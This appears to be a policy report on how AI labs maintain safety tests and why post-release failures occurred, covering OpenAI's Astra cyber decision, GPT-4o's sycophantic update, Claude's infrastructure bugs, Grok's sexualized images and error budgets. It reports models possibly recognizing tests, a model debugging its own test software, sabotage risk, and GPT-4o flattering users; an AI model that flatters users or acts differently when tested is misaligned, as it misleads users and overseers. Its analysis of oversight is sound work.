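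A test has to look like real work if the model isn't to recognize it as a test. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to models and had Astra and Sol each continue them in a simulated workspace. It then asked another copy of Sol to tell Astra's continuation from the original. Sol picked the simulated version 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing. This kind of test uses a lot of computing power but few experts.

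Rerunning tests is the least glamorous part of safety testing. In one evaluation, Astra spent 29 hours breaking into a copy of a web browser. Experts then noticed that the copy lacked some of the public version's security protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack. OpenAI also corrected Astra's scores on a health test nineteen days after the launch because it had set up the test wrongly.

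### What labs do when a test can't rule out a danger

Labs use some tests to show that a model is below a dangerous level of ability. An easy test works well for this as long as the model fails it. Once the model passes, the lab knows only that the model might be dangerous.

In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give significant help to someone making a biological or similar weapon, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3. In September 2026, Anthropic similarly wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 could help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and treated the model as if it could.

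Assuming the worst about a model's capabilities is sensible and saves work. If the safeguards are already in place, the model's exact capability level matters less, and Anthropic says it may spend less time determining it. A lab with a worn-out test therefore isn't always neglecting maintenance, but this approach works only while the lab has adequate safeguards for the level it assumes.

For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic relied on judgment instead of test scores to decide whether the model had reached the danger level, which was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The model had roughly reached the scores below which Anthropic ruled this out, so Anthropic surveyed 16 employees and reported that none thought the model had reached the level. It also wrote a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model so that it wouldn't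 depend only on this subjective assessment.

The survey was weak. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the lowest probability an employee could choose was "<50%". Someone who saw a 40% chance that the model could replace a junior researcher within three months would have given the same answer as someone who saw no chance. Five employees at first gave higher answers. Anthropic followed up and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model's abilities, though one never directly answered the question.

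METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this mainly on its own tests and the model's uneventful months in public use. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but didn't. METR's suggestions included surveying more people, using more neutral wording and adding an option below 1%. These changes would cost almost nothing, so a lack of money can't explain why they were missing, and neither can the difficulty of measuring AI.

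In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was right to release the model but that its system for making such decisions had broken down. He added that every other lab's system was worse.

### Testing time and missing reports

After speaking to eight people familiar with the process, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had begun giving staff and outside groups days instead of months to test models. One person who had tested GPT-4 recalled having six months, while some testers of the new o3 model had less than a week. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient.

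Automation makes tests quicker to run, but people still have to work out what strange results mean. Anthropic described a related problem in February 2026. Under time pressure, its staff had used its model Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it and fix problems. Anthropic didn't consider this a significant risk because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals of its own. But it warned that rushed teams might accept code changes they don't fully understand.

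Outside testers still get little time. Apollo had three days to test Astra and gave the short window as one reason for doubting its results. The UK institute couldn't finish testing how easily people could monitor Astra when it worked as an agent.

Labs have released some models without a published safety report. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that it wasn't a frontier model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a card in August. Early users had no way to check the test results, though a late card doesn't prove that a lab skipped its tests.

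The record has improved since then, at least at the two labs that publish the most. OpenAI published Astra's card on launch day, and Anthropic says it publishes a card alongside each model. A California law in force since January 2026 also requires large developers like these to publish a report with each new frontier model.

A system card describes a model at launch, but both the model and the tests may change afterwards. In May 2025, OpenAI opened the Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page for sharing test results on an ongoing basis, including how often models produced harmful content or failed to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). It promised to update the page "periodically" but gave no schedule, so readers can't tell when an update is overdue.

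Such a page could be quite useful if OpenAI ran the same current tests on every model still in use. In Astra's card, OpenAI warns readers not to compare the scores directly with those in most earlier cards, because it has since changed its policies, graders and questions. Updating a test makes it more informative about the newest model, but the results can't be compared with those of older models unless the lab runs the older models on the new test too. A lab in a hurry could easily skip that work.

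### Outside grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades labs twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven researchers and governance experts reviewed evidence on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators and graded each area against an absolute standard. The institute then averaged the grades.

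Risk assessment is the area most closely related to updating safety tests. Its six indicators cover tests for dangerous abilities, how hard the lab tries to bring out those abilities, trials of how much a model helps people, independent review, outside testing before release, and rewards for finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got C+, Meta got D+ and xAI got D-. OpenAI came out slightly ahead because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a wider range of outside testers.

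These grades are a reasonable guide to which labs do more testing, and the gap between the top three and xAI is large. They are much less useful for judging whether tests are up to date, because none of the six indicators measures how old a test is or how long the lab took to replace it. A lab could also get a C+ either because it didn't try hard enough or because nobody knows how to do better. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't see how far the reviewers disagreed.

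The evidence also stops at June 3, 2026. The institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before its staff used a model widely. By September, OpenAI required new models in the Astra family to pass alignment tests before internal use. The Hugging Face attack in July probably influenced this requirement more than the index did.

### The Astra decision

OpenAI's response to Astra in August 2026 is the best evidence against the view that labs neglect safety tests that have fallen behind their models. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, it had concluded the previous night that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra. A model reaches that level if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human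 help. No earlier OpenAI model had gone beyond High, the next level down.

Without waiting for proof, OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that fell short of new security rules and arranged more testing. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had told the government it planned to delay the release, so the claim of a delay doesn't rest only on the company's own statements.

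| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 7 | OpenAI announces that it can't rule out the Critical level and pauses some work on Astra |
| August 18 | Many Astra workloads are still on hold, as is the largest planned training run |
| August 28 | OpenAI restarts its large training run |
| September 1 | OpenAI confirms that Astra has reached the Critical level |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases Astra |

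Two delays overlapped. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the two-week pause in training to the Hugging Face attack, in which Astra played no part. The company delayed the large training run for future versions of Astra longer, while it set stricter security requirements. The August test results affected Astra's release and other work on the model.

OpenAI hasn't published its original planned release date, so the exact delay is unknown. The launch came 27 days after the announcement, so the test results can't have held up the release by more than about four weeks. At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities, and some small experimental training runs were still on hold.

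OpenAI used the four-week delay, which was short for a threshold this serious, to do maintenance. Because Astra might have memorized parts of ExploitBench, the company built a new version from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August, after the model's training data ended. The new set included flaws from August, and OpenAI reported the results on September 1, so the company must have finished the update within about a month. While taking the new test, Astra found two previously unknown flaws.

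The episode fits the earlier argument that maintenance gets resources when a launch depends on it. But like the training pause, it came within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI might have been less cautious without a recent attack.

### Too little funding or too hard a problem

Cybersecurity tests are probably the easiest to keep current, because a computer can check whether an attack worked and new flaws appear constantly. In February 2026, Anthropic said its existing cyber tests could no longer track progress. By September, it was reporting results on four other tests. If a lab as well funded as Anthropic lets its cyber tests lag for a year, the most likely reason is a lack of staff or attention.

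Safety testing is harder in biology. OpenAI says it is difficult to decide what score should count as dangerous on any of its three new tests for the Critical level. It consulted 14 outside experts and calls its thresholds preliminary. More money would buy more laboratory data, but developers still wouldn't know how well predicting mutations in a harmless virus measures the ability to design a dangerous one. Anthropic says restricted information limits what it can learn about the people who might build biological weapons.

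Tests of whether AI can do AI research have a similar problem, because the relevant projects take people months. Seven months after the staff survey, Anthropic still relied partly on judgment. It ruled out the danger level for Mythos 5.1 because the model had clear weaknesses compared with the company's researchers and because AI hadn't caused a sustained doubling in the company's pace of progress.

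Short testing windows have a different cause, which is the lab's choice of release date. Apollo could have used another week with Astra, and OpenAI would only have had to delay the release. OpenAI might reply that a nearly finished model didn't exist until late August, but it still chose how soon after finishing the model to release it.

A lab could help distinguish delays caused by lack of funding from those caused by difficulty by recording when it first noticed that a test was wearing out, when someone began work on a replacement, and when the replacement was ready. Suppose two tests each take 20 weeks to replace. Nobody is free to start on the first until 16 weeks have passed. Four people start on the second in the first week, but they reject three versions that don't measure the right thing. More staff would have sped up the first replacement a great deal, but might not have sped up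 the second at all.

Labs could publish these dates without revealing any test questions. If most of the time was spent waiting, critics who say labs underfund maintenance would have a strong case. If a well-staffed team spent most of it on failed attempts, David Robinson's proposal to hold off on stronger models would look more relevant than a larger budget.

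## Whether failures after release trace back to thin maintenance

Every lab sometimes releases something faulty, so a public failure is weak evidence that a lab neglects maintenance. The cause of the failure is better evidence. More staff might have caught a fault that nobody had time to look for, but if somebody noticed the fault and couldn't stop the release, the lab had enough staff and didn't listen to them. Four failures in 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough in public to attempt a diagnosis.

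### GPT-4o's flattery

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees and describes how the company released its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. Engineers built many versions of the update and tested the best few on some users. Those users preferred a version that staff called HH, which OpenAI later released, and were more likely to come back to it daily. How often people returned had become an important measure for the team that ran ChatGPT.

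The doubts about HH came from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team thought HH was too prone to prolonging conversations and praised users extravagantly.

Accounts of this warning differ. OpenAI wrote that testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing, and that some were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion happened outside the formal tests. The difference matters because a manager can more reasonably overrule a vague feeling than a named fault, particularly one the company has said its models should avoid. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, had a section against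 sycophancy.

The way OpenAI builds updates also made the fault hard to see. Engineers test many small training changes separately and then combine them. OpenAI thinks that several changes that each looked beneficial alone together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal subtracts 1 point for flattery and each of three new signals adds 0.4. Flattery still loses 0.6 points when any one new signal is added, but it gains 0.2 when all three are, so training starts to encourage it.

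A sycophancy test on the combined model could have caught this. OpenAI was working on one but hadn't finished it, while Anthropic had developed one in 2022. More staff might have finished the test sooner, but OpenAI was hiring rapidly and had known about the risk for some time, so low priority probably delayed the test more than a shortage of people did. The best-supported cause of the failure is the testers' lack of standing, since OpenAI had their warning before the launch and gave more weight to the users' approval.

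The quick rollback also fixed only part of the problem. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman had called too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. It didn't replace GPT-4o as the default model with the less flattering GPT-5 until August, more than three months later. The decision not to go back further is probably the clearest sign in the episode that OpenAI put capability ahead of upkeep, although an older version would also have been worse for people who used ChatGPT for coding.

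OpenAI had also missed an earlier warning sign. In March, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who thought ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and didn't yet search conversations for signs of psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. Those cases can't all be due to HH, which was the default for only a few days. More investigators would have helped only if someone had told them to look for distress.

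### Anthropic's infrastructure bugs

In August and early September 2025, three separate bugs made Claude give worse answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the first to August 5, when some requests to the Sonnet 4 model began going to servers set up for an unreleased feature. The bug affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the share, which peaked at 16% two days later. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so the bug affected some users much more than others. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

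The second bug began on August 25 and occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

The third bug was in the code that picks Claude's next token. The code used a shortcut to find the most probable tokens quickly, but the shortcut sometimes dropped the most probable one. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a related problem. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause, and this exposed the deeper bug. Sculley and colleagues had described this kind of entanglement ten years earlier. When engineers re-examined the exact method, they found that it was no longer much slower than the shortcut. A periodic review of old shortcuts might have led them to remove this one before it did harm.

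Anthropic's tests missed these problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A small share of misrouted requests is also hard to detect. Suppose a 500-question test normally gives a score of 80%, and Claude answers misrouted questions correctly half as often. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the expected score falls by 0.3 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves it by about 1.8. The test would need roughly 60,000 questions to detect the difference reliably. With 16% misrouted, the score falls by 6.4 points, which is easy to see, but only if the test questions go through the same routing as customers' requests. Anthropic has since begun running quality tests continuously on its production systems.

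Privacy rules slowed the investigation too. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its engineers have limited access to conversations that users haven't reported as feedback. They also had no good way to connect online complaints with recent server changes. Anthropic opened a public incident about four weeks after the first bug appeared. In *Model output quality* (2025), it thanked users for detailed reports that helped find the faults.

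The best evidence of strain comes from Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), he wrote that the company had already had capacity and reliability problems through much of July and August. This would fit the capability trap if the people handling those problems were also supposed to build better checks, but nobody has published how they spent their time. InfoQ also quotes a software engineer, Mike Hearn, who noticed that unit tests, which are small automatic checks on single pieces of code, seemed to be absent. His criticism is reasonable, but a unit test might have missed the token bug, which came and went depending on what other operations ran before and after it and whether engineers had debugging tools switched on.

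Anthropic had a similar episode in the spring of 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three faulty changes, all in Anthropic's products rather than the underlying models. On March 4, Anthropic reduced how long Claude Code thought by default, because long thinking could make the program appear frozen. On March 26, it tried to save time and money by clearing Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to an idle session. A bug also cleared the reasoning on every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it was doing things. On April 16, Anthropic told Claude to keep its final answers under 100 words unless a task needed more, which made its coding worse.

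| Fault | Introduced | First fix | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | August 5, 2025 | September 4 | 30 |
| Stray characters | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 |
| Dropped tokens | August 25, 2025 | September 4 | 10 |
| Less thinking by default | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 |
| Lost reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 |
| Word limit | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 |

Paying programmers noticed these faults. Because such customers can switch to a competitor, a lab has a reason to fix the faults, but it still has to find them first. Half of these faults lasted more than two weeks.

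A larger staff might not have found the lost-reasoning bug. It got past several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and employees who used the product. Two unrelated experiments hid it from staff. Anthropic later asked two of its models to review the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 didn't.

The word limit is different because Anthropic evidently could have tested it more broadly earlier. The limit had passed weeks of internal testing, but when Anthropic ran a broader set of tests after the complaints, one showed a 3% drop. Anthropic now runs that broader set for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and releases riskier changes gradually.

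A shortage of chips may have contributed indirectly. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that computing power was a constraint across the industry but that the Claude Code problems had specific technical causes. Both can be true, because five of the six faults involved changes or shortcuts meant to make Claude faster, cheaper or less wordy. A company short of chips has more reason to make such changes, and each change risks breaking something.

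### Sexualized images from Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X found they could tag Grok, xAI's chatbot, under someone's photo and ask it to undress the person or put them in a bikini. Grok posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) reports a total of about 3 million between December 29 and January 9, including 23,000 that probably showed minors.

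xAI's own rules prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and any sexualization of children. An xAI employee replied to a complaint on January 1 that the team was looking into tighter guardrails. On January 3, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. X removed some images and suspended some accounts. The following week it limited image generation, and on January 14 it said it had blocked the Grok account from editing photos of real people into revealing clothing for all users, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

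Punishing users after the fact could never have kept up, and blocking requests takes far fewer people. Looking at 3 million images for ten seconds each takes about 8,300 hours. Finishing in the same 11 days would have taken about 95 people working eight hours every day, and they would have seen most images after the public had.

xAI's two or three safety staff had the job of preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, according to The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, so the figure doesn't show how many people worked on image abuse. The three safety employees who left shortly before the images spread had led product safety, safety in post-training and reasoning, and the training of Grok's personality and behavior, according to Gold, in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*. Three departures would have emptied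 a team of two or three, so either the team had grown by then or the two reports count different people.

Losing them can't have helped, but the company's leaders already knew about the danger. The Post reports that safety teams at X had repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that the AI tools could produce sexual images of children or celebrities. Gold's sources say that X's safety team had little or no oversight of what Grok posted, and that Musk told staff at a meeting before the scandal that he was unhappy about restrictions on Grok's image generator. He had been pushing to make Grok more popular since May 2025, according to heise online's *Media report*. The Decoder recounts that former employees told reporters he regarded safety measures as censorship. Most of these people spoke anonymously and some may have had grievances, but their accounts agree with Musk's public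 statements.

Some maintenance may also have lapsed. One source questioned whether xAI still used outside tools to check for child abuse material. Thorn, which makes one such tool, told Gold that it no longer worked directly with X.

xAI might have argued that guardrails have costs. Adler, who thinks suitable ones existed, told Gold that they slow down responses, use more computing power and sometimes block harmless requests. But xAI accepted those costs in January, within about three weeks of the first wave of images, so the technology wasn't the obstacle. More safety staff under the same leadership would probably have produced more warnings.

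Outside pressure seems to have mattered more. Ofcom (2026), the British online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation on January 12, two days before X announced the broader block. Ofcom welcomed the change but kept investigating. The British privacy regulator also opened an investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. On January 26, the European Commission began investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, notes that by then the risks had already exposed users to significant harm.

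### The account OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a school, and then herself, according to DW. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 but hadn't told the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. Reviewers had found a violation of the usage policy but no "credible and imminent planning", OpenAI's threshold for going to the police. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed staff had considered a referral.

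About a dozen OpenAI employees looked at the account and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the law firm Edelson. A shortage of reviewers therefore doesn't explain the failure. Edelson is an interested party, though it takes these details from the Wall Street Journal.

This case resembles GPT-4o's in that employees were worried and leaders went ahead, but giving employees more authority is a less obvious remedy here. A tester who wrongly delays an update sets OpenAI back a few days, while a reviewer who wrongly reports a user exposes that person's private conversations and may send police to their door. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers see 10,000 accounts a year with violent content, and five belong to people who will attack someone. A strict threshold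 sends 50 accounts to the police, including one attacker. A looser threshold sends 1,000, including three. The police then receive 950 extra reports and have to work out which two come from the additional attackers. People can disagree about whether that is worthwhile, and hiring reviewers wouldn't settle that disagreement.

OpenAI has since loosened its threshold for referring accounts. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account if the company discovered it today. Nobody knows whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting eight months later.

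She also wrote in her letter that OpenAI had worked with experts on the criteria "several months ago", but she did not say when the looser criteria took effect. If they took effect before the shooting, OpenAI could have rechecked the accounts it had already banned for violence and might have found this one. Rechecking is dull maintenance work that needs people. For instance, 3,000 old cases at 20 minutes each would occupy about six reviewers for a month.

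paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that the shooter also had a second account, which OpenAI found only after police released her name. More engineers might have improved the system meant to keep banned users out. But OpenAI hasn't published what she did with the second account, so it isn't clear that finding it earlier would have changed anything.

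Altman apologized for not alerting the police. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

### Staff, authority or neither

| Failure | Would more people have helped? | Would more authority have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Somewhat, by finishing the test sooner | Yes, for the testers |
| Claude's bugs, 2025 | Probably, by building checks and tracing complaints | No sign of it |
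| Claude Code, 2026 | A little | No sign of it |
| Grok's images | Not much under the same leadership | Yes, for X's and xAI's safety staff |
| Tumbler Ridge, police referral | No | Possibly, but with more false reports |
| Tumbler Ridge, second account | Perhaps | No |

Thin staffing isn't clearly the main cause of any of these failures. It is most plausible for Claude's bugs in 2025, where the work was ordinary engineering and the reliability team had already had a difficult summer. In the GPT-4o and Grok cases, the main problem was how the people with authority responded to warnings. OpenAI misjudged one warning and reversed its decision within days, while xAI's leaders had heard repeated warnings and resisted restrictions in general.

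More staff or authority would not have reliably caught the lost-reasoning bug, because the reviewers who missed it were free to object but did not know anything was wrong. Better tools seem more promising for catching such a bug. The police referral needed a better rule, and OpenAI had to choose one without knowing how many dangerous users the rule would miss.

The companies' explanations may also understate staffing problems. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly blamed gaps in tests, reward signals and software. Admitting to having too few people is riskier for a company than admitting to a compiler bug, because customers and regulators would ask why it was understaffed.

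### Failures that never happened

Successful maintenance leaves no incident to study, so looking only at failures can be misleading about their causes. Suppose labs release 100 updates. Well-staffed teams handle 80, of which 5% (four) fail, and thinly staffed teams handle the other 20, of which 10% (two) fail. Someone who studied only the six failures would find that two-thirds came from well-staffed teams and might conclude that staffing doesn't matter, even though thin staffing doubled the risk.

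The same problem affects the case for giving testers more authority. By early May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, presumably including HH, but it hasn't published what the Model Behavior team thought of the others. OpenAI should clearly have listened if the team complained only about the updates that turned out badly. But if the team complained about all five, its warning about HH was much less informative, and a veto would have blocked good updates too.

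Outsiders occasionally hear when pre-release testing catches a problem, as when OpenAI shelved an Astra model that had failed its safety tests in the fall of 2026, but they don't hear about smaller catches. For example, after the bugs of 2025, Anthropic began checking new software for stray foreign characters before release. If that check stops a faulty version, engineers fix it and customers never find out.

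## Whether protected budgets and separate teams would help

The right remedy depends on the cause of the problem. A bigger budget helps a lab that can't pay for enough reviewers. It would have done little for the testers who doubted the GPT-4o update, because they had no say in the launch. It would also do little for an analyst whose job offers no path to advancement. Most remedies that companies and governments have tried address only one of these problems.

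### Google's error budget

In 2003 Google put Ben Treynor Sloss, a software engineer, in charge of seven people who kept its services running. He developed an approach he called site reliability engineering, or SRE. His *Introduction* to Google's SRE describes the arrangement he wanted to avoid, in which developers write software and a separate operations team runs it. Developers want to launch features, and the operations team wants nothing to break while it is on call. So the operations team adds launch reviews, and developers respond by having fewer "launches" and more "flag flips" and "incremental updates".

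The same could easily happen at AI labs. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card because it didn't consider the model a frontier model, and the flattering version of GPT-4o was an update to an existing product. Any rule that applies only to launches gives people a reason to avoid calling a change a launch.

Google's solution was the error budget. Product managers choose a reliability target for a service, and the budget is the amount of failure that the target permits. A service with a 99.9% target, for example, can be down for 43.2 minutes in 30 days. Developers can launch what they like until the budget runs out. Then launches stop and engineers work on reliability.

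Google usually counts failed requests, since some part of a worldwide service is nearly always working. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes an imaginary game that receives a million requests in four weeks and is allowed to fail 1,000 of them. If it fails more, the team may release only top-priority repairs and security fixes until the service is back within its target. A single incident that uses over a fifth of the budget requires a written review. The chief technology officer settles disputes.

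A total freeze is supposed to be rare. Google Cloud (2018) calls it a drastic step and suggests first agreeing to spend more time on reliability and less on features. But even the threat of a freeze affects developers, because a careless release in the first week of a quarter could block a launch they care about in the tenth.

The error budget mainly addresses a lack of authority. Engineers who want to stop a launch can point to a limit that both sides accepted months earlier, so they don't have to win an argument just before the launch. This only works if management backs the limit. Google's *Embracing Risk* concedes that the system relies on the SRE team having the authority to stop launches, and that a team having trouble launching may choose to loosen its target.

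### A limit on routine work

Google also limits these engineers to spending 50% of their time on routine operations. Google's *Eliminating Toil* calls this work "toil", meaning work that tends to be manual and repetitive, that a machine could do, and that doesn't improve the service. Engineers spend the other half of their time writing software that reduces future toil or improves the service. Google adopted the limit because unchecked toil can fill everyone's week.

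Managers enforce the limit by measuring how people spend their time. When a team exceeds it, managers send bug reports back to the developers who built the service and put those developers on call until the team's workload falls. Developers whose software keeps breaking therefore spend some of their time dealing with the failures.

Some toil is unavoidable. An engineer in a team of six is on call for two weeks in every six, as main or backup responder, which takes up at least a third of their time, compared with a quarter in a team of eight. In Google's surveys, engineers spent an average of about 33% of their time on toil, but some reported none and others 80%.

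The limit works like a protected budget measured in hours, so it is well suited to countering the capability trap, in which managers under pressure take hours from prevention. An AI lab would need to protect those hours from launches as well as emergencies. For example, it could guarantee the specialists who test new models two days a week to update the tests, whatever the release schedule.

Google also tried to raise the status of maintenance through SRE. Between 50% and 60% of the engineers had passed Google's normal hiring process for software engineers, and the rest had nearly qualified and knew more about areas such as networking. They could transfer easily to product teams. Google cited the 50% rule to assure recruits that they weren't joining an ordinary operations department.

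Yet Google also warns its engineers that "you can't make a career out of grunge". It seems to have improved the standing of the people who do upkeep by giving them other work as well, and left routine upkeep about as unglamorous as before. This evidence comes from Google's own account, which doesn't compare promotion rates for SRE and product engineers.

A lab could offer enforcement analysts a similar arrangement, reserving half their time for building filters and investigating new kinds of abuse. Some analysts would need training in programming. The main danger is that the lab would meet its limit on routine work by handing that work to contractors, who might have lower pay and standing than the analysts had.

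### Why safety failures are harder to count

An error budget works best when a computer can tell whether a request succeeded. Anthropic's routing bug of August 2025 shows that this can be difficult. The bug sent about 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers. If each of those had counted as a failure, the bug would have used up a monthly error budget of 0.1% in less than four days. But the servers still replied, with worse answers on average, so a monitor that only checked for replies would have recorded successes.

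Misuse is harder still, because a lab counts only the cases it discovers. In a hypothetical example, 100 serious frauds get past a lab's filters each month and its budget allows 50. Investigators find 20, so launches continue. The lab then triples its investigative staff, who find 60, and launches stop even though users are no worse off. This gives developers a reason to want fewer investigators.

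Failures also differ in severity. Google compares an address book that sometimes doesn't show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to someone else. The two faults might produce the same number of errors, but only the second would justify shutting down the service.

Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer, makes a deeper criticism in Surfing Complexity's *Error budgets and the legacy of Herbert Heinrich* (2021). Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, reported in 1931 that for each major workplace injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. If that ratio were fixed, preventing small accidents would prevent large ones. Later research contradicted him. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had gone six years without an injury or incident before it exploded in 2010, and one study found that airlines with more nonfatal incidents had a lower risk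 of passenger deaths. Hochstein argues that error budgets depend on much the same assumption, since they mostly provide information about small, frequent failures. A lab could stay within such a budget for years and learn little about its risk of a catastrophe.

Even for ordinary outages, the error budget can fail to give a team a workable response. Niall Murphy co-edited the book that made SRE famous and later led the same kind of work for Microsoft's cloud. In *What SRE Could Be* (2022), he writes that he has seen a team use up its budget for the next twenty years, and that people don't understand well how to respond. With a 99.99% target, an outage of about seventeen and a half hours would be enough to do this, and few companies would stop launching products for two decades as a result.

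Murphy also thinks companies tend to fund reliability in a "sawtooth" pattern, with plenty of help during a big outage and very little afterwards. OpenAI's pause in training after the Hugging Face attack might turn out to be one of these peaks. A fixed rule should smooth out the pattern, but Murphy's experience suggests that many companies have such a rule and still fund reliability this way.

Treynor Sloss himself has come to doubt that error budgets are enough. In *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) write that some losses, such as privacy breaches, now need "error budgets of zero". They describe a 2021 outage that began when a program for reclaiming unused computing capacity received wrong data about an important service. The program scheduled a cut to the service's capacity but waited several weeks so that someone could object. Nobody did, because the system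 never notified anyone.

Google now maps in advance how a system's controls could fail. Each analysis takes a few engineers some weeks, and Google has found hundreds of dangerous scenarios this way. The method is closer to what David Robinson wants from AI labs than an error budget is. It suits test environments and access permissions, which engineers can map, but nobody can yet map the inside of a model this way.

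A lab could still use an error budget for safety if the budget counted overdue upkeep instead of harm. The lab might allow three safety tests to be past their replacement dates at any time and stop launches when there is a fourth. It would know the number exactly, and finding more fraud wouldn't use up the budget. However, someone would have to check changes to the replacement dates, since a team in a hurry could extend them.

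### The European code

The European Union has come closest to putting resources for safety into law. Its AI Act sets rules for companies that supply general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them one accepted way to show that they comply. The code's eighth commitment, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, contains the relevant promises.

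Under Measure 8.2, companies that sign the code promise that their management will oversee how much staff, money, information and computing power goes to the people who manage "systemic risks", chiefly weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. The resources must be "appropriate" to the risks, but the code gives no figures. Ordinary fraud and unreliable servers mostly fall outside the measure, so it covers only some of what a lab has to maintain.

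The code's appendix on testing is more specific. Evaluation teams should get enough computing power, staff and engineering help, and outside evaluators should also get adequate time. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most tests. Apollo Research had three days with Astra. Because the 20 days are only an example, OpenAI didn't necessarily break a promise, but a regulator could reasonably ask why Apollo had so much less time.

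Measure 8.1 of the code addresses authority. A company can satisfy it by having a board committee oversee systemic risk, making the heads of research and product responsible for the risks they create, and assigning an executive to monitor those risks. That executive must not also run research or product development. OpenAI's reporting line for safety runs through research, which wouldn't meet this description by itself. But OpenAI may have given the monitoring job to someone else, and the code allows other arrangements.

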